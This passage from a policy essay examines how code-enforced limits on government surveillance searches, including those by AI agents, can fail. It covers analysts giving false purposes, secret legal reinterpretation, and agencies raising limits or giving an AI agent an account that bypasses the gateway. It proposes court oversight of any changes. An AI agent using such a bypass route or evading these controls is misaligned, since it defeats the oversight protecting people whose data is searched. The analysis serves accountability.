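An analyst can give a false purpose. One who knows Wrenfield's former wife might want to read about the divorce. The messages of March 3 and 5 would still justify the search, the attorney would approve it, and the log would show a valid purpose. The National Research Council acknowledged that no technical system can stop people with authorized access from misusing what they see, and that agencies can only deter them with audits and punishment. It cited about a dozen incidents in which NSA analysts had used the agency's data to track their partners. A log might show that the analyst spent an hour on the divorce messages and two minutes on those about sensors, which would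 raise suspicion but not prove misuse.

The software can also enforce the wrong meaning of a rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that such guarantees hold only if someone has translated the written policy into code correctly. In 2009 the NSA defended its alert list by reading a rule about searches as if it covered only archived records. A gateway built on that reading would have let every comparison through and logged no violations. Similarly, agency lawyers could decide in secret that a name chosen by an AI agent is not a search term. The gateway would then accept Wrenfield's address without a reason or an approval, and every test based on the new definition would pass.

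Writing rules as code does make such a change easier to find, because programmers must state exactly what counts as a query. Each year, the government could publish the gateway's definitions and submit them to the FISC with the procedures. The court could then require the government to get its approval before changing any definition. But the court might approve a broad reading, and its opinion might stay classified for months, as the March 2026 ruling has.

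Finally, the agency controls the settings. It could raise the limit from five Americans to 500, let a supervisor approve a whole list with one click, or give the AI agent an account that bypasses the gateway. The National Research Council noted that controls on use mainly restrain analysts and others without authority, and that detecting misconduct by leaders requires several independent audit paths. Software settings are usually harder to change than office procedures, which can delay a hasty order but also slows necessary corrections.

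The FBI could require two people, one of them from the Justice Department, to approve any change to the gateway, and have the system automatically notify the FISC of each change. Because both agencies answer to the same president, they might agree to a change that the court would reject. The notice would give the judges a chance to object, but someone could switch it off too, so the court should expect a signed report of the current settings every day and treat a missing one as a compliance incident.
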